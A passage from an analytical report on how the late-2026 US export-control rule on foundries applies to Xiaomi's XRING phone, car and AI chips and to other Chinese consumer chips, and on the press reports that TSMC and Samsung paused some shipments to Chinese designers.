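Xiaomi also designs a chip for the second job. It announced the XRING D100 together with the O3 and a third chip, the O100. According to 凤凰网科技's *小米玄戒三芯集结* (2026), a Chinese launch report, the D100 is a 3 nm chip with 20 general-purpose cores, a 16-core NPU and support for up to 160 GB of memory, enough to run a 200-billion-parameter language model inside the car. Xiaomi itself calls the D100 an AI chip. HotHardware's *Xiaomi Taps TSMC for 3nm XRing O3 Chip with LPDDR6* reports that Xiaomi's deal with TSMC covers all three chips.

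The launch reports give the D100's cores and memory but no speed, so its TPP has to be estimated from the hardware it is meant to replace. Xiaomi's current SU7 and YU7 cars use Nvidia hardware that delivers 700 TOPS, as 失魂引 (2026), in *小米玄戒D100炸场，补齐L3落地的最后拼图，3nm智驾芯片有多能打？*, notes. It would be odd to spend years on a successor that was slower. If the D100 only matches that figure, and if the figure refers to dense 8-bit operations on a single chip, then

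TPP = 700 × 8 = 5,600

which is over 4,800 by a comfortable margin. The dividing line at 8 bits is 600 TOPS. If the 700 TOPS were a 4-bit figure, the TPP would be 2,800 and the chip would be below the line, and a figure that counted sparse operations could have the same effect. Carmakers' advertising rarely makes this clear.

失魂引 writes that the most expensive models from three rival Chinese electric-car makers, NIO, Li Auto and XPeng, all use chips of the companies' own design, on computing platforms that exceed 2,000 TOPS. At 8 bits, such a platform has a combined TPP of more than 16,000. BIS applies the threshold to each chip, so the number of chips matters. Three equal chips would each have a TPP of at least 5,333, above the threshold, while four could each have about 4,000, below it. XPeng has advertised 750 TOPS for its Turing chip and uses three in its best-equipped cars. Again assuming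 dense 8-bit operations, each chip has a TPP of 750 × 8 = 6,000, which is above the threshold.

Carmakers also have reasons to use more powerful chips. 失魂引 describes how they are fitting new models with hardware for Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver need not watch the road. They plan to switch the function on with a software update once the law allows it. A Chinese safety standard for automated driving takes effect in July 2027. The share of driver-assistance chips above 4,800 will probably be larger by then than it is today.

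### How the rules treat a powerful chip that is not for a data center

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is still controlled if it is made for cars rather than data centers, but it may be eligible for licence exceptions.

TSMC can't use those exceptions when it ships a Chinese carmaker's chip, so it needs a licence, just as it does for a television chip with a hundredth of the performance.

Once Xiaomi has received its O3 chips, it can classify them by their actual performance and use, and they are no longer under 3A090.a. A car chip with a TPP of 5,600 remains under 3A090.a after delivery, so if Xiaomi sent spare car chips to a workshop in Thailand, it would still be shipping a controlled chip. The shipment might qualify for the exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), which BIS created in October 2023 and which depends on giving BIS notice, or for ACA. To use either exception, a company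 has to show what the chip is for, which is easier for a carmaker than for most companies.

Xiaomi's move from Nvidia to its own chip therefore puts it at a legal disadvantage. On the same assumptions, the Nvidia hardware also has a TPP of 5,600. But Nvidia is American, so the foundry can normally deliver the chips to it without a licence, and Nvidia can then rely on the exceptions when it sells them for cars. The D100's designer is Chinese, so the foundry's first shipment needs a licence and the exceptions don't apply to it. 失魂引 gives cost as Xiaomi's first reason for designing its own chip, because buying one means paying several suppliers' margins. Any saving now has to be weighed against the licence requirement.

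The November rule may have changed little for the largest of these chips. NIO says its own driver-assistance chip, the 5 nm NX9031, has more than 50 billion transistors. That was well above the 30 billion limit, so the chip could not have passed the transistor test in 2025 either. The D100 may also be over the limit. The O3 has 24 billion transistors, with ten general-purpose cores and a four-core NPU, and the D100 has twice as many general-purpose cores and four times as many NPU cores. Cores differ in size, and the D100 doesn't need everything that a phone does, but it would be surprising if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

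If the D100 exceeded the existing limit, TSMC already needed a licence to deliver it when Xiaomi announced it in August. Xiaomi may have expected a licence or been counting on the higher limit for 2027, or the D100 may be smaller than its cores suggest. In any case, reports that the November rule newly restricts all car chips are probably wrong about the most powerful ones.

### The O100 and the mini-PC

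The third chip in Xiaomi's launch, the O100, is an AI accelerator for phones, homes and cars rather than data centers, which shows how hard it has become to separate AI chips from consumer chips. It has 14 NPUs and is made at 6 nm, with its layers stacked as whole wafers. 凤凰网科技 reports memory bandwidth of 1.22 terabytes per second, almost eleven times that of the O3. Together, the two chips are supposed to run a language model at 330 tokens per second.

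BIS defines high-bandwidth memory as memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. At the O100's 1.22 terabytes per second, any package smaller than 610 square millimeters exceeds that threshold. If the O100's stacked memory is ordinary working memory (DRAM), the package probably contains high-bandwidth memory and would not have benefited from the higher transistor limits planned for later years. The separate control on high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c, wouldn't apply to the chip as a whole because it exempts packages that combine memory and logic and mainly do processing.

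Counterpoint Research's *From Smartphone to AI* (2026) describes Xiaomi's AI Cube, a prototype mini-PC that combines all three chips, the O3, the O100 and the D100, and draws 150 watts. Neither a desktop mini-PC nor a car is a data center, but the prototype gives BIS an argument because it shows that the D100 isn't tied to driving. It can run a large language model anywhere with a power socket, and a foundry can't know how many of the chips it makes will end up in cars.

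This argument applies to a chip that can hold a model of 200 billion parameters. A 12 nm television processor can't, so the argument doesn't show that BIS was right about phone and television chips.

### Where each chip falls

The table gives TPP at 8 bits, based on the assumption that the advertised rates are dense. "Presumption only" means the chip's real performance and use would leave it outside 3A090.a.

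| Chip and use | Designer's headquarters | Process | Transistors | TPP | What brings it under 3A090.a at the foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRING O1, phones | Beijing | 3 nm, TSMC | 19 billion | about 350 | Presumption only |
| XRING O3, phones and tablets | Beijing | 3 nm, TSMC | 24 billion | 800 to just over 1,600 | Presumption only |
| Amlogic processor, televisions | Shanghai | 12 nm, TSMC | well below 30 billion | below 100 | Presumption only |
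| SiEngine SE1000, cockpits | Wuhan | 7 nm, TSMC | 8.8 billion | 64 | Presumption only |
| XRING O100, AI in consumer devices | Beijing | 6 nm, TSMC | unknown | unknown | Presumption, performance unclear |
| XRING D100, driver assistance | Beijing | 3 nm, TSMC | unknown | 5,600 if it matches 700 TOPS | Presumption, and probably performance |
| XPeng Turing, driver assistance | Guangzhou | unknown | unknown | 6,000 | Performance, and almost certainly the presumption |
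| Television or car chip at 28 nm | China | 28 nm | varies | far below 1,600 | Nothing |
| Qualcomm or MediaTek phone chip | United States or Taiwan | 3 nm | varies | below 4,800 | Normally nothing |

The rule covers four of the seven named chips only because of the presumption. These four include all the chips for phones, televisions and dashboards. The driver-assistance chips are strong enough to be covered without it, so BIS has not mistaken weak chips for strong ones in their case. One can still argue about whether 4,800 is a sensible limit for a car.

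### Older processes

Many of the chips in televisions and cars are made on processes too old for the presumption to apply. Cheaper television processors still use 28 nm, and the small controllers that operate a car's windows, brakes and battery generally use even older processes. Chips that manage power or amplify signals aren't logic chips, so the presumption doesn't cover them either. Only a few of a car's chips therefore depend on advanced processes, but the manufacturer can't finish the car without them.

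Phones have fewer alternatives because the main processor has to fit billions of transistors into a small area and run on a battery. No phone maker could sell a flagship with a 28 nm processor. The rule affects only a small share of the chips in a phone, television or car, but the affected chips matter most in a Chinese-designed flagship phone and least in a simple television.

### Chips that Chinese companies buy

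Most Chinese phones contain a processor designed by a company other than the phone maker. Qualcomm and MediaTek are approved designers, so a foundry can clear their chips even if they all go into Xiaomi phones. BIS's list also includes Realtek, a Taiwanese company that sells television chips, and NXP, Infineon and Texas Instruments, which supply carmakers.

The O3's numbers raise a question for these companies, because an approved designer's data sheet has to indicate that the chip is outside 3A090.a. If Qualcomm sold a phone chip with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 12, it would be outside 3A090.a only because it is for phones, and the foundry would have to presume that 3A090.a covered it until the designer's figures overcame that presumption. BIS did not specify in its January 2025 text whether a designer's statement can settle the chip's purpose as well as its speed. Common sense suggests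 that it can, and since neither company is Chinese, many of the foundry's shipments to them would not need a licence anyway. But phone NPUs are getting faster, so BIS may have to answer the question before long.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of Xiaomi's phones that use its own processors, but it must be small. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts Steven Tseng and Rebecca Wang, quoted by TechSpot, expect Xiaomi to make its O3 processor in limited volumes and keep depending on Qualcomm and MediaTek for much of its range. The O3 first appeared in two products that are not mass-market, a folding phone called the Xiaomi 18 Fold and a large tablet called the Pad 9 Pro Max. Xiaomi shipped about 168 million phones in 2024, so each million phones with its own processor would be about 0.6 percent of that total. Oppo's share may be zero, since it has not been shown to use a main processor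 of its own since it closed Zeku.

Xiaomi's in-house processor can matter to the company even if only a small share of its phones use it. The processor gives Xiaomi more control over its plans and, according to TechSpot, a stronger position in negotiations with suppliers. A long delay would threaten Xiaomi's investment in the processor far more than the number of phones in shops. 凤凰网科技 puts that investment at more than 21 billion yuan over five years.

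### From exposed chips to held orders

Specifications show which chips a foundry needs a licence for, but not which orders it has stopped. すまほん!! asks in its headline whether the O3 is in danger, which is a reasonable question given the chip's specifications, but its article doesn't report that TSMC has held back any O3s. 박 (2026) writes in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* that the halt in shipments did not cover every chip for the Samsung customers named in the press, and that its scale is unconfirmed.

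Timing also makes it harder to infer from a chip's data sheet whether shipments have stopped. Xiaomi said in August that the O3 was already in mass production, and the first devices went on sale in the autumn, so TSMC must have delivered a good number before the rule took effect. Xiaomi may have enough in stock for a folding phone and a tablet, or it may have been waiting for its next delivery on 19 November. The D100 and the O100 aren't due on the market until 2027, so a wait for a licence could delay their launch without interrupting any shipments. Nobody has publicly identified an Oppo chip whose specifications one could check.

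## What has been reported and said about the paused shipments

The Financial Times, Reuters, Nikkei Asia and the Seoul Economic Daily supplied nearly everything the public knows about the pauses. Articles in at least five languages repeated their reports within days, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. The reports leave little doubt that TSMC paused shipments of some advanced chips to Chinese designers, and Samsung probably did the same. There is less evidence about phone and car chips, and the claim that television chips were affected seems to have come from a headline.

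### From the rule to the first reports

BIS released the rule on Monday 16 November. A warning about foundries followed on Tuesday, two days before the first report of a stopped shipment, and was a forecast of lost business for Korean suppliers. The Electronic Times noted that six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Under the new rule, Chinese designers would no longer gain a legal advantage by hiring one of them.

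The Financial Times published that report on Thursday 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to *엔비디아도 부족한데 삼성·TSMC까지?* (김, 2026), an article on a Korean business news site, several people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that TSMC and Samsung had informed Chinese customers that the two companies would stop shipping certain processors while they applied to the US Commerce Department for licences.

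The Russian business news agency Prime (2026) summarised the story in *СМИ: TSMC и Samsung приостановили поставки электроники в Китай* the same day, at 2:27 p.m. Moscow time (6:27 a.m. in Washington). It said the foundries had notified customers "in recent days", so they must have decided on the pauses before the rule was in force, with about three days to study the published text.

Reuters followed within a day. 박's article, timed at 5:30 on Friday morning in Seoul, already cites Reuters, so Reuters had published a first version by then unless 박 updated the article later. The Straits Times carried the fullest version of the Reuters report on Friday afternoon. Two unnamed people who had seen TSMC's written guidance told Reuters that TSMC was suspending some advanced orders it had already accepted, and had given instructions to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers obtained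 US licences. Reuters doesn't claim to have seen the guidance, so its account of the document depends on their memory and reading of it.

A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November. Reuters could not verify how those chips came to be made. The claim suggests that the now-closed route had been used for AI chips as well as phone chips, as BIS feared.

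Nikkei Asia's report is harder to assess because the account here comes from Faisal, who wrote about it on a small Pakistani technology site on 21 November. According to Faisal, Nikkei reported that TSMC had paused shipments for several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed whether it was complying with the rule. Faisal's article is also the source here for a Seoul Economic Daily report about Samsung's customers.

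Faisal's account of the Reuters story matches the original in most details, including the list of regions in which TSMC is checking intermediaries. But Faisal writes that TSMC told customers to halt their orders, whereas Reuters describes an instruction that affected orders be halted, which may have gone to TSMC's own staff. Faisal also misdescribed the legal change. Faisal can therefore be trusted on the outline of Nikkei's report, but probably not on its exact wording.

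The last of these early reports, Morales's article for the American technology site Tom's Hardware, appeared on Sunday 22 November. It is the earliest report known to mention televisions.

### Three reasons for one pause

The reports disagree about why TSMC was holding chips, and the reason affects how long a hold should last. The Financial Times reported that the foundries had applied or were applying for licences, so they had already concluded that they needed them. Reuters reported that the customers were obtaining the licences, perhaps because only they, as the chips' designers, can supply some of the details an application requires. Nikkei described a compliance review, which means TSMC had not yet decided whether some of the shipments needed a licence.

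These accounts can all be true if TSMC was treating customers differently. Xiaomi is known to have its headquarters in Beijing, but TSMC might need weeks to find out who controls a small designer in Singapore that belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company. A review ends when TSMC is satisfied, whereas a hold pending a licence ends only when BIS decides.

Reuters and the Financial Times also describe different things being stopped. A paused shipment consists of chips the foundry has finished or nearly finished, so the customer notices their absence at once. A halted order may cover wafers the foundry has not started. An advanced chip takes roughly three months or more to make, so a phone maker whose order TSMC halted in November might not notice a shortage until the following spring.

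### Samsung's customers

The only Samsung customers named in these reports are Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Kunlun designs chips for data centers, and ByteDance is among the large Chinese companies that want their own AI processors. If Samsung stopped shipping such chips, the pause affected the kind of chips that BIS set out to control and is not evidence of how the rule affects phone or car chips.

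It is less clear that Samsung stopped shipping to both Kunlun and ByteDance. According to Prime's summary, the Financial Times named them as examples of Samsung's Chinese customers. 박, also summarising the Financial Times, adds that the halt did not cover everything Samsung supplies to them. But Faisal, summarising the Seoul Economic Daily, says without qualification that Samsung "has halted shipments" to both.

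These versions may not conflict. Samsung is both a foundry and one of the world's largest memory makers, and the presumption about advanced logic chips doesn't apply to ordinary memory. Samsung could therefore stop shipping a customer's processors and still sell that customer memory for servers. The Korean newspaper may also have had better sources inside Samsung than the Financial Times did, but Faisal's one sentence doesn't show who they were.

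No report names a phone, television or car maker among the customers whose chips Samsung stopped. The consumer electronics examples all concern TSMC.

### Phones

The Financial Times's claim about phone chips consists of a lawyer's opinion and some background, and neither reports a particular stopped shipment. According to すまほん!!, a lawyer briefed on the matter told the newspaper that TSMC and Samsung now needed licences for consumer chips made on advanced processes. That correctly describes the law as it applies to Chinese designers. The background is that TSMC makes processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo phones.

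Other outlets merged these parts as they repeated the story. Prime wrote that the restrictions had affected consumer electronics, including phone processors. 김 wrote that such chips *may* be affected, and 박 wrote that the effects were *expected* to spread to them. すまほん!! combined the two parts and concluded that phone chips for all three companies might be delayed, which is a fair inference for Xiaomi.

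The evidence that Oppo is affected is weak, because MediaTek or Qualcomm may have designed the processors in question. In the available summaries, the Financial Times does not report that Oppo designed a chip or that TSMC had stopped one. Oppo and vivo therefore seem to be listed among the threatened companies because TSMC makes the chips in their phones, whoever designed them.

The evidence is stronger for Xiaomi because of a passage in Faisal that appears to come from Nikkei Asia. In it, people briefed on the matter said that some of TSMC's best-known Chinese customers were affected, including Xiaomi, "which is developing its own mobile processors". They were evidently thinking of Xiaomi as a chip designer. But "affected" could mean that TSMC had stopped Xiaomi's chips, that it was reviewing them, or only that the rule now covered them.

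Reuters' reporting gives some indirect support for a halt to phone chip orders. If TSMC halted all unlicensed orders from Chinese designers at 16 nm and below, it halted Xiaomi's 3 nm orders too. But Reuters focuses on AI processors and names no Chinese phone maker. Its sources may have been interested mainly in AI chips, or TSMC may have dealt with AI chip customers first.

### Cars and televisions

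The same passage in Faisal mentions "many Chinese automotive chip developers", and the article also refers to autonomous-driving chips. Nikkei Asia was therefore probably the first outlet to name car chips, on or before 21 November. Its sources, people briefed on the matter, apparently named no company. A company name would help, because TSMC could have been holding the largest driver-assistance chips for reasons that predate the November rule.

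The headline of Morales's article states that the new controls "threaten smartphone, TV, and automotive chips", which describes a risk to television chips. It is unclear whether Tom's Hardware was the first to mention televisions or took them from another outlet. Faisal's article, published a day earlier, mentions only "other consumer-electronics silicon", and a writer looking for a familiar example could easily have chosen televisions. The example is legally sound, but no known report names a television chip company whose order TSMC or Samsung stopped.

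The table gives each claim with the earliest outlet known to have made it.

| Claim | Outlet and date | Source | Stopped or at risk | Customers or products named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Samsung pause some processors for Chinese customers | Financial Times, 19 November | Several unnamed people | Stopped | "Certain processors" |
| TSMC halts affected orders at 16 nm and below | Reuters, by 20 November | Two unnamed people | Stopped | Chinese designers, mainly of AI chips |
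| TSMC holds shipments during a compliance review | Nikkei Asia, by 21 November | Unclear in Faisal's account | Stopped, perhaps briefly | Several Chinese and non-Chinese designers |
| Samsung halts shipments to two AI customers | Seoul Economic Daily, by 21 November | Unclear in Faisal's account | Stopped, though perhaps only in part | Kunlun, ByteDance |
| Advanced consumer chips now need licences | Financial Times, 19 November | An unnamed lawyer | At risk | Phone chips |
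| Xiaomi and Chinese car-chip designers are affected | Probably Nikkei Asia, by 21 November | People briefed on the matter | Unclear | Xiaomi, no car-chip company |
| Television chips are under threat | Tom's Hardware, 22 November, or an earlier outlet | Unclear | At risk | None |

### How much the foundries held back

None of these reports gives a figure for the scale of the pauses. 박 calls the scale unconfirmed, and the other accounts use words such as "some" and "certain". Judging the scale would require knowing how many wafers or finished chips each foundry was holding, for which designers, and at what stage of production. Without those details, the pauses could have stopped a handful of AI designs or nearly every advanced chip for Chinese designers.

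TSMC's accounts show that customers headquartered in China brought in less than a tenth of its revenue in 2025. That is a loose upper limit on the held chips' share, because it includes chips at 28 nm and above, which the presumption doesn't cover. The held chips were therefore a small part of TSMC's business, though they could still be most of what a particular Chinese designer was waiting for.

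It is also unclear how much a pause in shipments would have affected deliveries in November. Foundries deliver in batches, so a customer whose next batch was due in January would have lost nothing in the last week of November, even if TSMC had formally put its account on hold. Faisal and すまほん!! both report that goods already in transit on 19 November could continue under the old terms until 21 December. A foundry that rushed to ship finished chips between Monday and Thursday would have reduced the effect of its own pause.

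These accounts also date from the rule's first four days, so they can establish that the foundries stopped some chips but not how long the stops lasted.

### What companies and governments said on the record

TSMC made the clearest public statement. It told Reuters in an e-mail on 20 November that it "is aware of and will comply with" the new BIS regulations "as applicable", and that it does not comment on market rumours. TSMC neither confirmed nor denied a pause. If it had not paused any shipments, it would have had some reason to say so, because its customers were reading the same reports. But large foundries rarely discuss individual customers, so its silence about a pause is weak evidence either way.

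According to Faisal, neither TSMC nor Samsung had publicly confirmed which products they were holding by 21 November. On the same day Popa (2026), in *Samsung leadership shake-up names new memory and mobile chiefs*, still attributed the Samsung halt to the Financial Times, which suggests that Samsung had not confirmed it to that outlet. (The change of managers was a separate piece of company news.)

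Xiaomi did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Faisal, who doesn't make clear which outlet had asked and mentions no reply from Oppo, vivo or any car-chip designer. Their silence is easy to understand, since a company that hopes for a licence has little to gain from quarrelling publicly with the agency that grants it, and a listed company such as Xiaomi has to be careful about what it tells investors.

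The Chinese commerce ministry was blunter. According to Faisal's summary, it said it would take countermeasures if the rule went ahead. The ministry probably spoke before 19 November, since its threat was conditional. A Straits Times headline from the same days describes the warning as a response to "new AI chip restrictions", so Beijing seems to have been objecting to the rule as a whole. Neither Faisal's summary nor the headline suggests that it singled out phone or car chips.

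Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was more cooperative, saying that the country could facilitate US checks on the use of AI chips and would not allow anyone to circumvent export controls, according to another headline in The Straits Times. His remarks were also about data centers, although the rule also closes the packaging routes to Singaporean chip designers. BIS had left foundries out of the press release introducing the rule. Governments were therefore mostly arguing in public about rented computing power while the foundries were sorting through their customers.

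### Why a foundry may hold more than the law requires

A foundry that holds Xiaomi's O3 processor while it waits for a licence is doing what BIS requires. Over-compliance, which means refusing or delaying a transaction that the law allows, therefore explains little of the pause in Xiaomi's processors. The pauses can look like over-compliance because a rule about AI seems to have stopped chips that have little to do with AI. If anything, it is less clear why the reports say "some" shipments were paused rather than all.

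Over-compliance is more plausible for the non-Chinese designers in Nikkei's report, though some of those holds may also have been compulsory. A designer based in Singapore or Malaysia lost the packaging routes in November and may need a licence, as Xiaomi does, unless BIS has approved it.

In the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, 이 (2026) reports in *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* that foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to export certain advanced chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. That is broader than Morrison Foerster's account, which ties the requirement to particular countries and to Chinese ownership. If the newspaper is right, TSMC would need a licence to export such chips even for a small European designer, unless that designer was approved or authorized. TSMC would then have good reason to stop and check the documents of customers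 with no Chinese connection.

Under the guidance that Reuters described, TSMC is to check where a customer operates, who its parent company and major shareholders are, which company does its chip packaging, and what route the chips take. It must do this even for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

Legally, a designer's major shareholders matter only as clues to its ultimate parent. Suppose a Chinese investment fund owns 30 percent of a designer in Taiwan. The designer may have no Chinese parent, but TSMC has to hold the chips while it finds out whether the fund controls the designer in some other way. If the designer turns out to be independent, TSMC has delayed a legal shipment without having decided to be stricter than the law.

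The foundry's incentives favour waiting. Let *p* be the probability that a shipment needs a licence the foundry doesn't have, *F* the cost of shipping it unlawfully, and *D* the cost to the foundry of a delay. Waiting is the cheaper choice whenever

p × F > D, or p > D ÷ F

US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is higher, and a company can be liable even for an honest mistake. As an invented example, suppose a shipment is worth 10 million dollars and a few weeks' delay costs the foundry 200,000 dollars in storage and late payment. With a possible fine of 20 million dollars, the cost of delay divided by the fine (D ÷ F) is 0.01, so the foundry should hold the chips unless it is at least 99 percent sure that it may ship them. The maximum fine is not typical, but the example leaves out the possibility that BIS restricts the foundry's own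 access to American equipment, which would cost TSMC far more than any single fine.

The customer's losses barely enter this calculation. A phone company that misses its launch may lose much more than 200,000 dollars, but that loss affects TSMC only if the customer takes its business elsewhere. This is hard to do, because few factories can make a 3 nm chip and those outside China face the same rule.

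TSMC also has a recent reason to distrust what customers tell it. In October 2024 a research firm found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip (Fortune, 2024), and TSMC cut off a customer that had been passing chips on. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the United States tightened restrictions on it in 2020. After this, TSMC's compliance department is unlikely to accept a new customer's description of its owners without checking.

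Two details in Reuters' report suggest that TSMC has gone beyond the rule on purpose. Chinese designers may generally use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, but only if their chips contain no high-bandwidth memory and need no advanced packaging. A separate control covers high-bandwidth memory. The packaging condition is more surprising, because the presumption doesn't cover a 28 nm chip with flat transistors, however it is packaged. TSMC may be worried that its older dies will be packaged with a more powerful die from another factory, since it would then have helped to build an AI processor without making the main part.

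TSMC halted orders as well as deliveries. The licence requirement applies when a company ships a chip, so TSMC could lawfully keep making wafers for Xiaomi and store them until BIS decided. But nobody else can use a chip designed for Xiaomi, so a refusal would leave TSMC with wafers it could not sell. If other customers want the same production line, stopping the order is the better business decision. Even if BIS approved a licence quickly, the designer could then wait several more months while TSMC makes the chips.

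Shipments paused because of uncertainty should gradually resume as TSMC reviews its customers, and the non-Chinese designers should get their chips first. A clarification from BIS about ownership or the countries covered could speed that up. It would not release Xiaomi's processors, because TSMC already knows that Xiaomi is a Chinese company.

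## What happened under earlier restrictions on foundries

TSMC had stopped supplying Chinese customers because of US restrictions at least three times before November 2026. In 2020 the United States deliberately cut off Huawei's supply of phone processors. A November 2024 order on AI chips apparently did not affect phone chips, and in early 2025 TSMC could still supply phone chips if an approved company packaged them.

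### The order of November 2024

In October 2024, a die made by TSMC was found in Huawei's AI processor. TSMC had made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that passed its dies on to Huawei. Sophgo's wafers were worth roughly $500 million, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). TSMC reported the find to the US Commerce Department, which responded with a letter within weeks. The department's letter restricted China-bound chips of 7 nm or more advanced designs that power AI accelerators and graphics processors, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Korea Times (2024). The restrictions took effect on 11 November 2024.

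BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing anything. This is fast, but outsiders have to rely on people who have read the letter, and the published accounts disagree about whether it covered phone and car chips.

Most of the evidence suggests that TSMC's halt was limited to AI chips. TSMC told Chinese customers that it would no longer make AI chips for them at 7 nm or smaller, according to Reuters' *TSMC to suspend production of advanced AI chips for China from Monday* (2024), which summarises the Financial Times. According to Wu's *TSMC halts supply of 7nm and below AI chips to mainland China* (2024), an insider at TSMC told the Chinese news site Icsmart that Washington wanted to shut Chinese companies out of TSMC's 7 nm and newer processes altogether. TSMC was negotiating to confine the restriction to AI chips and spare other customers, such as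 designers of smartphone chips. Those talks were still going on when the halt began, so Wu's article doesn't report how they ended.

Two accounts describe a wider halt, but neither is strong evidence. Nover, in *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*, wrote that the letter applied to all chips of 7 nm or smaller, which looks like the Reuters report with its limit to AI left out. Wccftech's *TSMC ending 7nm and advanced chip shipments to Chinese firms* says TSMC was also stopping shipments of phone and car chips, but it first describes the halt as covering every 7 nm chip, then as covering only chips for AI, phones and cars.

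Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 3 nm phone chip, is a better test of whether the order covered phone chips. Devices using it went on sale in May 2025. Such a chip takes at least three months to make, and Xiaomi then had to build the phones and stock up for the launch, so TSMC was probably making it around the start of 2025. TSMC would have needed a licence to deliver the chip if the order had covered it, and nobody seems to have reported one.

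The order therefore probably spared phone chips, though their designers had to answer more questions. TSMC planned to strictly review Chinese customers' new projects on advanced processes to make sure the chips were not for AI or other restricted purposes, according to *Reports Indicate TSMC to Tighten Scrutiny on Chinese AI Chip Clients* (2024) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

The same is likely for cockpit chips, which resemble phone processors. Driver-assistance chips are less clear, because they are designed mainly to run neural networks. S&P Global's *Chips and challenges*, written for the car industry, describes the order as covering advanced chips "used for AI applications", which could mean only data-center chips or also chips that steer cars. All About Industries (2024) adds "dual-use" chips, meaning chips for other purposes that could also accelerate AI. No known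 report names a car-chip designer whose deliveries stopped.

Nobody announced an end to the halt. Wu's source called it temporary, and Chen and Shen reported in *Five key impacts of TSMC's 7nm AI chip sales halt to China* that AI chip projects begun after 11 November would need approval from the US Commerce Department. Less than twelve weeks later, the January 2025 foundry rule gave foundries a general test, which an AI chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors could pass. This may be how some Chinese AI designers got the 7 nm access that The Straits Times reported. If so, the 2025 rule was easier on some AI designers than the order before it, though it made more work for phone chip designers.

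### The shipments held in early 2025

Foundries had to comply with the new rule from 31 January 2025. By 8 February, TechNode's *New US sanctions halt TSMC shipments* (2025) reported that TSMC had told a large group of Chinese designers it would suspend shipments of their chips at 16/14 nm and below unless a company on BIS's approved list had packaged them. TSMC also required a copy of an official certificate from the packaging company before shipping, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms*.

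Both articles and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025) draw on the same report by ijiwei, a Chinese semiconductor news site, so they count as one source. The report is fairly reliable because senior executives at several of the affected designers confirmed the instruction to ijiwei.

None of the articles names a designer. TSMC sorted chips by node and packaging company, regardless of purpose, so a 12 nm television processor from a Chinese packaging plant was held up just as an AI chip was. According to DIGITIMES, designers that already used an approved packaging company could expect little disruption, while the others faced severe delays. The delays were probably worst for customers of Chinese packaging companies such as JCET, the largest, because BIS approved no company headquartered in China.

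Consumer processors and the controllers in solid-state drives usually have fewer than 30 billion transistors, but a low count helped only if TSMC or an approved packaging company could vouch for it. TSMC was therefore asking for evidence that the rule told it to obtain, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China* suggests that TSMC was being stricter than the rule and that these chips should have been exempt.

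It may have demanded more from some customers. A source told ijiwei that for certain sensitive orders, designers had to outsource every step from tape-out (the release of the finished design to the factory) to testing, and could not intervene. BIS's routes around the presumption did not require this. TrendForce links the demand to "white gloves", a Chinese expression for middlemen who hide the real buyer, as Sophgo had done.

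### How designers moved their packaging

For most designers, the solution was to send their dies to another packaging company. BIS's list of approved companies, *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025), included Powertech and Ardentec in Taiwan as well as the larger ASE and Amkor. Wang and Li, in *Taiwan OSAT firms set to benefit from TSMC's enforcement of BIS whitelist*, expected Taiwanese companies to win the new business. Some of the work could stay in China, because BIS did not restrict where an approved company did it and Amkor has a plant in Shanghai.

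Designers could also leave TSMC for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. DIGITIMES's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* raised this possibility for their 14 nm orders. That was a much bigger step, because they would have to adapt their designs to SMIC's process.

There are no published figures for how long the moves took. A new packaging company may need a new base for the die and new test programs, and customers often want the reliability tests repeated. One standard test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks. A designer that already had a second, approved supplier might have switched within days, but one without a backup probably needed a few months. Car chips were likely the slowest to move, because carmakers ask for more test samples and usually have to approve a change of supplier.

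Some Chinese companies had been receiving chips without a licence after independent packaging and testing companies confirmed that the chips were not controlled, according to 박's summary of the Financial Times. Reuters says that under the old procedure TSMC checked a design's computing power and other technical characteristics. The Financial Times's account fits the rule better, because TSMC could rely on a Chinese chip's transistor count but not on the performance its designer stated.

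### A Chinese phone chip that got through

When BIS published the foundry rule, TrendForce reported an expectation that most processors for consumer devices, apart from graphics chips, would be exempt because they had fewer than 30 billion transistors and were packaged by trusted companies. The most prominent Chinese test of this was Xiaomi's O1, which has 19 billion transistors. Liang and Li reported in *Xiaomi vaults to 3nm with XRing O1* that the chip appeared in the 15S Pro phone and the Pad 7 Ultra tablet. TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring 01 SoC Floorplan Analysis* (2025) confirmed from a teardown that TSMC had made it.

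Some observers were surprised that Xiaomi, a Chinese company, could still use TSMC's 3 nm process for its O1 chip. TrendForce reported the explanation that US restrictions mainly targeted AI chips and left consumer chips alone. That fits the outcome but describes the law loosely, because the presumption covered the O1 like any other 3 nm chip from a Chinese designer. The O1 probably avoided the restrictions because of its transistor count. However, Xiaomi does not seem to have said who packaged the chip, so it may instead have been made under a licence.

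Xiaomi's O3 is better evidence than the O1. TSMC could have delivered the first batches of the O1 before 31 January 2025, but it must have made the O3, which was in mass production in August 2026, entirely under the 2025 rule.

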